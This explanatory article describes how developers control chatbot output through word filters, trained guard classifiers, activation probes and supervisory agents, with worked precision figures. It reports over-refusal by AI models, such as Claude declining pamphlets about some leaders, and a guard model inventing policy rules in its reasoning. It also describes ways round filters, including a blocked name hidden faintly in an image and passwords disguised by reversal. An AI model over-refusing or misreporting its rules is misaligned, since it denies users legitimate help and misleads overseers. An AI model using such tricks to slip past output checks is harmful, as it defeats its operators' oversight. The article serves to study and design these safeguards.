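# Controlling what chatbots say: static filters, trained classifiers and supervisory agents

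## What it means to control a chatbot's output

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that write a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this training is not robust enough on its own. Companies therefore place separate controls around the model. These controls check its inputs and outputs, and some can alter a reply before the user reads it.

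Controls on a chatbot's output are meant to prevent two kinds of harm. The first is misuse, where a user wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and the control protects other people. The second is harm to the user, who may be suicidal or becoming dependent on a program that is always available. A control against misuse faces an opponent who will keep rewording the request. When the user is the one at risk, there is usually no opponent, and the reply may do more damage than the request.

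A nurse might ask a general-purpose chatbot at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. This is an ordinary professional question with a useful answer, but someone planning an overdose could type the same sentence. A lonely user might tell a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, that she has cancelled on her friends again because it understands her better. Her message contains no request and nothing that a provider would forbid. The chatbot's reply matters, and so does the word "again", which shows that she has done this before. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) lists five patterns that its supervisory system, SHIELD, should catch. One is "social isolation reinforcement", in which the chatbot discourages human relationships or approves of the user's withdrawal from them.

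### Where a control can act

When the nurse presses send, a control can act on the input before the model runs. It then has her question and any earlier conversation, but no reply to judge. Input checks also cover material other than typed text. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for a software library for building such controls, also describes checks on documents that the chatbot looks up and on its calls to outside tools.

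Next the model processes the question, producing a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. An activation probe reads those numbers. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind take them from a layer in the middle of the model and feed them to a very small classifier, which returns a score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can run a separate countermeasure instead of continuing with the reply. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce the numbers anyway.

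Chatbots commonly display text while the model is still producing it, so developers must choose whether to finish scanning each chunk before the user sees it. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from the manual for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes both options. By default, the system holds back each chunk until it has scanned it, which delays the reply. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so the user may read something inappropriate before the system cuts off the rest.

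Some classifiers assess a reply while it is being generated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, developed at Anthropic, that first assesses the prompt alone and then judges the reply in batches of tokens, each together with the conversation before it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates from the opening of a reply how harmful its likely continuations are, so that a control can step in before a harmful sentence is generated.

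A control that checks the finished reply has more information than one that acts earlier. It can detect whether the model has already declined the request by itself, in which case there may be nothing to block. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, found that checking only the reply preserved more useful answers than checking the input as well, but let somewhat more harmful text reach the user. The system must also either hold back the whole reply until it has been checked or retract text that the user has already begun to read. If the chatbot can also run code or send e-mail, the check may come after the damage is done.

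The last opportunity for control comes after the conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for misuse that is visible only in aggregate. This cannot change the reply the nurse has already read, but it can lead to a warning, an account ban or better controls later. Looking over a longer period is clearly useful in the lonely user's case, because one cancelled evening means little.

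Some systems work between these points, reading the conversation as it unfolds. The supervisory component in *EmoAgent* (2025) reviews the dialogue after every three turns. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), a second language model evaluates a coaching chatbot's conversations as they happen.

A refusal on the screen can come from several places. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, distinguishes three: an error when the input fails a validation check, a stop by a classifier during streaming, and an ordinary text reply in which the model itself declines. The developer's program receives each in a different format, and the developer chooses how to present it to the user.

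### What a control can do once it fires

Detecting a problem settles nothing about the response to it. The main options are these:

- Block. The control withholds the reply and shows a standard message in its place (a hard block).
- Resample. The system discards the reply and asks the model for another. In Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, the manual page of a toolkit for checking model output, the new request includes the reason why the first attempt failed, and the developer sets the number of retries.
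- Add instructions. Anthropic's systems can append text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. The component in *EmoAgent* likewise gives the chatbot advice for its next replies.
- Fall back to another model. A less capable model answers the flagged request, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out for developers.
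- Warn. SHIELD leaves the chatbot's reply in place and adds a warning message for the user. The monitor in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* begins with a check-in and relevant resources; if the signs are serious, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the professional who is treating the user.
- Rewrite. The system replaces the flagged reply with a new one that should keep whatever was harmless and useful. In the design by Hu and colleagues the new reply passes through the same filter once more, and a second flag leads to a hard block.
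- Only log. The system records the detection and changes nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for trying out a control before it affects customers.

Deleting part of a response is cruder than rewriting it. Guardrails AI gives the example of a toxic-language check that turns "damn you!" into "you!", which is no better as an answer. AWS's version replaces personal details with tags, such as {NAME} for a name.

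The point at which a control acts limits what it can do. It can rewrite a reply only after the model has produced one, and adding instructions helps only if the model has yet to write the passage in question. Once text is on the screen, blocking it means retracting it.

### Three architectures and where they blur

Every control combines a way of deciding with an action. A static filter applies a fixed rule, such as a word list or a text pattern, and triggers a fixed response. It doesn't learn from data, so the same text produces the same result until someone edits the rule.

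A trained classifier, also called a guard, is a model that has learned to score text, or another model's internal state, as permitted or harmful. It typically returns a number, which a threshold converts into a verdict. The system's response to that verdict is built separately and is often a hard block.

A supervisory agent is a language model that reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot and can warn, advise, rewrite replies or stop the conversation. Because it can write text as well as reach a verdict, it can fit its response to the particular case. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a system for mental-health support, pairs the chatbot with a judge agent that checks replies against a clinical scheme for rating counselling conversations, and the chatbot then refines them. The wider term "mediation layer" covers any component between chatbot and user that can change what the user receives, not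 just pass or block it. This includes supervisory agents that rewrite replies but not those that can only end the conversation.

| Architecture | How it decides | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Static filter | A fixed rule that people write | A fixed refusal or a deletion |
| Trained classifier | A learned score and a threshold | A block, or any other action that the developer attaches |
| Supervisory agent | A language model's reading of the conversation | A warning, advice to the chatbot, a rewrite or a stop |

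Real systems do not fit these categories very well. In the pipeline that Hu and colleagues tested on Microsoft's own benchmark, a commercial classifier flags text and a small language model then writes a replacement. The result is a mediation layer, although no agent supervises the conversation. Language models can also serve as classifiers. Anthropic uses the word "classifiers" for Claude models that are "prompted or specially fine-tuned" to detect violations. Kramár and colleagues made classifiers out of standard Gemini models without training them for the task, by putting a fixed detection instruction before the text and taking the model's answer as the verdict.

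SHIELD is the hardest system to categorize. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe it as an existing language model that a special prompt turns into an "on-demand safety classifier", but it also writes an intervention when it finds a problem. A component's output seems a better guide to its category than its developers' label. A component that returns only a verdict is a classifier, even if its underlying model could generate longer text. One that writes text for the user or the chatbot is a supervisory agent, so SHIELD belongs in that category.

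Large providers run several controls together. OpenAI (2025) listed blocklists, classifiers and human review among its protections against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layered safeguards for a model with advanced hacking abilities: refusals by the model itself, system-level classifiers (including some that read activations) and detection after the fact.

### Recall, false positives and precision

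Three rates describe how well a control detects harm. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful. The first two describe the control's behaviour on each kind of exchange separately. Precision depends in addition on the base rate, meaning how common harmful exchanges are in the first place:

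precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and the other 999,000 are harmless. A control with 90% recall catches 900 of the harmful ones. The table shows the outcome at two false positive rates.

| Invented example | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
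| Harmful exchanges flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 64% |

If a control wrongly flags one harmless exchange in a hundred, eleven out of twelve of its flags are wrong, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. At that rate, a person who sends fifty harmless messages a week would get a false flag about every other week. If the rate were about one in 2,000, they would get one about every forty weeks.

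This constraint applies to every classifier, however well designed. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, proves a general bound in terms of the ratio of recall to false positive rate. The bound applies to human judgement as much as to neural networks. If one case in a hundred is positive, a control needs a ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. If one in a thousand is positive, as in the invented example, it needs a ratio of at least 999. The two controls in the table have ratios of 90 and 1,800.

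The lower false positive rate is similar to that of a real system. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic without letting it affect users, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the previous generation. Those flags include correct ones, so the false positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. At that rate the system would flag 500 exchanges in a million, fewer than the 900 correct flags in the table. Either it misses many of the requests it looks for (help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) or, more probably, such requests are rarer than one in a thousand. If they were one in ten thousand, a control with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% would have a precision of about 15%.

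Test sets can hide the problem because their makers fill them with difficult cases. SHIELD had 63% precision, 59% recall and a 5% false positive rate on a benchmark where about 13% of the chatbots' replies were inappropriate. If only one reply in a thousand were inappropriate, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of roughly 1%. Nobody knows the true base rate for companion apps, and it may well be higher than one in a thousand. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against AI-assisted deception, sensibly recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

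How much precision is enough depends on the action a flag triggers. A false flag that leads to a hard block denies the nurse her answer, while one that adds a line about where to find help delays her by a few seconds. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, so a false flag at the first stage only leads to a second check. One of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built sent about a tenth of all traffic to its second stage, a rate that would be too high if each flag meant a refusal.

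All three rates also depend on someone labelling the exchanges as harmful or harmless. A single psychotherapist labelled them for the SHIELD benchmark. Hu and colleagues had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 conversations, and brought in two more reviewers when the two disagreed. It is easier to judge a recipe for nerve gas than a companion chatbot's reply to a woman who has cancelled on her friends, and a recall figure for replies like the latter can be no more reliable than the labels used to calculate it.

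## Static filters and fixed refusals

A static filter starts by normalising the text, because a computer treats "Overdose", "OVERDOSE" and "0verdose" as different strings. A typical filter converts everything to lower case, replaces look-alike characters (a zero for an "o", or a Cyrillic letter for a Latin one), deletes invisible characters and reduces repeated spaces to one. Then it compares the result with its list. The simplest entries are exact strings. Others are patterns, which programmers write in a compact notation called regular expressions. One pattern can match many strings, such as any that contain "kill", then at most two other words, then "myself". To ban a topic, the developer usually makes a longer list of the words people tend to use about it. If any entry matches, the program withholds the message or the reply and shows a prewritten sentence instead.

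Static filters need very little computing power. Standard algorithms can search a text for ten thousand entries in a single pass on an ordinary processor. Because the results are repeatable, a developer who receives a complaint can reproduce the fault, find the entry responsible and delete it. Anyone who has the list can read the whole policy, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a trained classifier.

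The weakness is that the filter compares characters and has no access to what they mean. Suppose that a developer who is worried about self-harm lists "overdose", "lethal dose", "suicide" and "kill myself", and that five messages arrive:

| Invented message | Result |
|---|---|
| At what dose does this painkiller become dangerous? | Passes |
| What are the early signs of an overdose? | Blocked |
| My essay is about suicide in *Hamlet* | Blocked |
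| ¿Cuántas pastillas son demasiadas? (How many pills are too many?) | Passes |
| I cancelled on my friends again. You understand me better. | Passes |

The nurse's message passes the filter. That is right for her but possibly wrong for someone planning an overdose who sends the same words, and no entry on the list could separate the two. Her likely follow-up question, about the signs of an overdose, triggers a refusal. The lonely user's message contains nothing that belongs on a list. The developer could add a pattern for cancelling on friends, but it would also match a message from a user who cancelled because of flu, and it would miss "stayed in again". Filtering the companion's reply would be no easier, because there are too many ways to tell someone she is better off at home to list them all.

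### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's developer interface, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT product, not the model.

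One of 404 Media's examples shows the strength of filtering output. A request to read "reyam divad" from right to left also failed. The reversed name was presumably not on the list, but the model's answer would have contained "david mayer", which the filter could match.

The list probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Zittrain later asked the company about his own name. According to his account in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025), OpenAI told him that the filter was a patch from early 2023 and covered a tiny number of names. It said that it added names because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. Zittrain had never complained,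 but somebody at the company had apparently spot-checked a few professors' names and disliked the results for his. OpenAI said that a more refined replacement was on its to-do list. Turley's name still triggered the refusal in April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, tried it.

Hood and Turley objected to a false statement, but the filter could recognise only a name, so it also blocked true statements about them and about anyone who shares their names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also describes an attack by Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, who put the name in faint lettering inside an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user might not have known why. A website owner could similarly keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding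 a blocked name to it.

The fixed message gave no reason for the refusal, and conspiracy theories about a member of the Rothschild family soon spread. The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* reports OpenAI's explanation that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection. By then the company had removed the block. When asked about the episode, ChatGPT replied that it could normally mention any name. A model has no information about a filter outside it unless somebody supplies it, so a chatbot's answers about its own censorship are unreliable.

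### Keyword libraries and vanishing replies in China

OpenAI's list was a short, improvised fix, whereas in China keyword lists are part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Under the standard, providers are to use keywords, classification models and other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input, and to suspend service to users who keep entering it. For models that run on a user's device, the standard requires a safety review of the output with keyword libraries or similar technology, and regular updates whenever the device is online.

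The figures come from an appendix on preparing safety assessments, marked "for reference". A keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, be updated at least weekly, and cover 17 risks. Eight of these, such as incitement to subvert state power, concern what the standard calls socialist core values and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are forms of discrimination and need at least 100 each. These minimums total 2,500, so a provider has considerable freedom in choosing the other 7,500.

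The same appendix describes two banks of at least 500 test questions each. The model must refuse the questions in the first bank but not those in the second, which cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, where a cautious developer would be most tempted to refuse everything. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. CSET thinks it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

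A model that answers one forbidden question in twenty can pass this test and still cause its provider serious trouble. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the separate blocking that Chinese services add. According to the abstract, training alone is too unreliable for information controls that the state enforces strictly. Lantern, which develops tools for getting round censorship, summarises some of the measurements. On DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, the blocks on users' input stopped exactly the same queries in all five rounds of testing. Blocks on output were much less consistent. Of the 349 queries that led to one, only 29 did so in all five rounds.

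A consistent filter can still produce these irregular output blocks, because a language model words its answer differently each time and a fixed list can match one version but miss the next. A static filter's repeatability is therefore more useful on inputs, where the user supplies the text.

Users can see some of these blocks happen. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot, when asked about Tiananmen Square, began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and showed a stock apology. In Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but when the letters "Liu" began to appear, evidently for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, the whole answer vanished, including the scientists' names, which were not forbidden. A filter that uses a plain word list can avoid showing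 forbidden text by holding back as many characters as its longest entry, a delay that readers would hardly notice. DeepSeek's service showed the text first, which suggests either that its designers did not want even this delay or that the check was slower than a word list.

Reporters Without Borders also found that questions in English, French and Japanese brought nearly the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Chinese. A Chinese word list would have missed most of the questions in the other three languages. The provider may keep lists in many languages, but part of the behaviour probably comes from the model.

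### Refusals that come from training

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, then rewarding it for declining similar requests. This creates a tendency to refuse that is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so developers can't read or edit it as they would a word list. The tendency usually extends to paraphrases and other languages that a word list would miss, but it is less predictable, and a skilled user can sometimes prompt the model into complying.

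The best way to tell a trained refusal from an external filter is to run the model without the service around it. ChatGPT's name filter disappeared in the developer interface, but the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model appears to go deeper than the service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), citing tests by Naseh and colleagues, reports that R1's censorship of political questions carries over to other models that developers trained on its output, which would be impossible if the restriction existed only in DeepSeek's servers. The paper also separates "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive answer. Static filters are good at hard censorship, while soft censorship is hard to detect from outside because an evasive answer looks like any other answer.

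A ban can also be an instruction given to the model before the conversation, such as the one OpenAI used to limit ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. According to *ChatGPT dostal zákaz používať niektoré slová*, an article on the Slovak news site interez.sk, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, because training for a "nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, trolls or pigeons unless the answer really needed them. A word filter could not have made that exception, so it would have blocked answers about goblins in fairy tales. The model can make it, but is not guaranteed to do so.

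### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is a false positive in which a chatbot declines a harmless request. Both word lists and trained models produce it. To measure it, testers send the chatbot harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and count how many it declines. They also need a set of harmful requests, because a chatbot that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. The two question banks in the Chinese standard follow this design.

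It is hard to decide what counts as harmless. One way around this is to compare a model's responses to requests that differ in a single detail. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. WCBI (2026) gives an example from the same Associated Press story, in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined when the subject was Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. If a pamphlet about Trump or King Charles is acceptable, it is hard to see how the others would harm anyone but their subjects. A developer might answer that a user in Thailand could be imprisoned for such a pamphlet, but that is a reason for a warning and perhaps not for a refusal.

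Companies that buy chatbots for their staff can sometimes choose how much over-refusal to accept. Slack, the workplace messaging service, gives administrators three settings for its content filters: maximum, default and none. Slack says they may want to change the setting so that the filter doesn't block legitimate questions about company policy or security. When Slack's assistant can't answer, it usually says so and may suggest a different question, instead of showing only an error message.

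### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has tried to build a similar response into the model itself. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) identify a weakness of refusal training, which is that it teaches a model to judge what the user seems to want. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when they reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, although it asked for the same information.

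Safe-completion training judges the reply. In the first stage the model learns to choose among answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a reason and an alternative. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety falls with the severity of a violation. Helpfulness is high if the reply does what the user asked, but it can also be high if the reply offers relevant alternatives and explains its refusal well. Invented scores for the pyrotechnics question show the effect of multiplying them:

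| Possible reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full calculation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General advice and where to find the figures | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same advice with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

A bare refusal is safe but earns almost no reward in training. When asked the real question, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, withheld the numbers, pointed to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match this approach. Under the new policy, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information is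 otherwise harmless.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. The safety gains were larger from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but GPT-5 Thinking is also newer and more capable, so these gains can't all be attributed to the training method.

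Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The prompts included harmless questions that looked dangerous, to test for over-refusal. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale.

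That scale somewhat favours the new method. It gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3, so a model gains a point or two just by learning to add alternatives to its refusals. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where a model can do little except refuse and offer alternatives. The human ratings are better evidence. Three to five outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

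Work since then has mostly gone in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replies that explain and offer safer alternatives. Its own method changes only how refusals read, not which requests the model refuses. This is more conservative than OpenAI's approach, which changes what the model refuses.

A safe completion could give the nurse the maximum dose on the label and say what to do if someone has exceeded it, which is also a reasonable reply to a person at risk. It is unclear whether the training reliably produces such replies, since Yuan and colleagues break down their results for illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not for self-harm. The method helps the lonely user even less. She has asked for nothing that a model could partly withhold, and the reward rates one reply at a time, so it can miss a habit that builds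 up over weeks. Safe completion also does not replace an external check, such as a separate system that rewrites flagged replies, because the model that writes the answer also decides how much to leave out.

### Where a fixed rule is still the better tool

Word lists fail mainly because people can express the same idea in other words. Matching exact characters works better for passwords, secret access keys and the addresses of known phishing sites, which are harmful only in their exact form. A copy with one wrong character is usually useless. Slack's protections, for example, include URL filtering against phishing. A model can still disguise a password by spelling it backwards or putting spaces between the letters, so the filter needs to normalise text thoroughly, though even that won't undo every disguise.

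Static filters also work well for known identifiers. Anthropic checks uploaded images against hashes of known abuse material. Somebody has already made the difficult judgement about the original image, so the program only has to recognise it again. Payment card numbers have a fixed length and a final digit calculated from the others, so a filter can check the arithmetic as well as the pattern. The arithmetic alone rules out about nine in ten random strings of digits. A language model could also do these checks, but more slowly and with occasional mistakes.

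Legal names are a harder case, as Turley's experience shows. If a court orders a company to keep a name out of its chatbot's answers, the company needs something close to a guarantee, which training can't provide. Zittrain, discussing the filter that blocked his own name, argues that models are so unpredictable that only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word. That argument supports blocking a name when the order covers the name itself, but not when the model once invented a story about the person, because the filter then removes far more than the story. A company that does block a name could at least say so in the fixed message, and review the list often enough to catch another case like David Mayer's.

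Fixed replies are useful when the wording must be exact. If a user writes "I want to kill myself", the number of a crisis line has to be correct, and a language model that writes each reply anew may get a digit wrong. A clinician can approve a fixed message once, and every user who triggers it will receive the same text. The filter will miss people who describe the same intention less directly, so a provider can't rely on it to find everyone at risk. But it takes little enough computation to run on every message, and an unnecessary helpline number does little harm as long as the chatbot also answers the question.

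## Trained classifiers: how they reach a verdict

A trained classifier learns from thousands of examples what harmful texts have in common, so it can recognise wording that nobody thought to put on a list.

### From a policy to a threshold

A developer starts with a written policy that describes what the classifier should stop. A policy on self-harm might forbid instructions for an overdose but permit information about safe doses. People or language models then use the policy to label each text in a large collection as permitted or harmful.

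In training, the classifier computes a raw score z for each text. A standard formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, +3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. The training program compares the result with the label and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error. Wrong results near 0 or 1 add much more to the error than wrong results near 0.5.

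A classifier made this way never sees the policy, as OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It has to infer the policy from the labels. If the questions about dangerous doses in the collection are all labelled "harmful", the classifier will flag the nurse's question, even if the policy explicitly allows it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a precaution against this kind of error. The developers matched unsafe prompts such as "How to make a bomb" with generated safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

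The developer still has to choose the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's first system of that name. The researchers tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

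Kramár and colleagues instead gave each type of error a weight and minimised the total. Their classifiers detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security only 2. The classifier they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Security engineers are therefore more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged. The same could happen to the nurse if a developer gave a self-harm classifier a safety margin, so that it flagged some probably harmless requests in order to let fewer harmful ones through. Nobody could learn this from the written policy, because it omits the weights and limits.

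### Guards with fixed categories

Perspective, the best-known early classifier for online text, came from Google's Jigsaw unit and could at first judge only whether a reader's comment was "toxic" (Fortune, 2017). Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Toxicity is a poor measure of whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, since dangerous instructions can be polite and a companion chatbot that encourages a user to stay at home may sound kind.

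Newer guards sort text into several categories of harm. Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are language models trained for this task and released for anyone to run. Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information, copyright and jailbreak attempts. The jailbreak category applies only to the user's input. Qwen3Guard returns a category and one of three levels (safe, controversial or unsafe). For a reply, it also reports whether the chatbot refused.

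The Qwen Team trained its guard model on about 1.19 million examples, many of which other Qwen models had labelled by vote. To find the controversial ones, the team divided the data into two halves and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by varying the proportion of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then judged the half it had not seen. Where the strict and lenient classifiers disagreed, the team labelled the example "controversial". Developers using the guard can treat controversial content as safe or unsafe.

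Whether a classifier treats controversial cases as safe or unsafe changes the results a great deal. The usual measure is the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. On the Aegis benchmark of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 when it treated controversial cases as unsafe and 76.0 when it treated them as safe. On a benchmark from OpenAI, the corresponding scores were 68.8 and 81.3. The order reversed because the people who labelled the two benchmarks had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

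This makes rankings of guards less informative than they look. The Qwen Team reports an average score of 90.0 on English prompts for its largest Qwen3Guard model, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard and 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. But the 90.0 uses the better of two settings on each benchmark, and a developer has to choose one in advance. With either setting alone, the average is about 86, roughly level with WildGuard. The choice matters less on chatbots' replies, where Qwen3Guard scores about 84 to WildGuard's 80.

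A fixed guard also performs badly outside its categories. On the Qwen Team's own set of politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and WildGuard 17.8, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in strict mode. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were probably applying policies that don't treat most of these prompts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a similar gap in the case of the lonely user. None of its categories covers a reply that approves of her withdrawal from her friends, so it would probably pass the reply even if it applied those categories accurately.

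### Guards that read the policy when they run

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes the text to classify and a policy that the developer has written. The model works through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. A companion app's developer could write a paragraph on replies that discourage friendships, test it on a few hundred replies and revise it the same afternoon. A guard with a fixed policy would need new labelled examples and retraining for the same change.

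This flexibility comes with lower accuracy and speed. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the company gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. The larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner in 52.2% and GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model, in 43.2%. The test is demanding, but a developer who combines several policies in one request can still expect frequent mistakes.

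The written reasoning is useful for finding out why a verdict was wrong, but it is not always faithful. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that differ from the developer's policy. A company that shows users this reasoning to explain a refusal might be quoting a rule that isn't in the policy.

Because reasoning takes time, OpenAI doesn't apply Safety Reasoner to everything. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first identify texts that concern the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. In some product launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

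### Activation probes

A text guard has to process the conversation again from the beginning, which an activation probe avoids. For each token, the simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of the chatbot's internal numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

raw score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the internal numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant as it does for any other classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small text guard with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 20,000 times as many.

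A probe's weights work only with the model they were trained for, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model. Outsiders also can't run a probe without access to the model's internal state, whereas a text guard can check the output of any chatbot.

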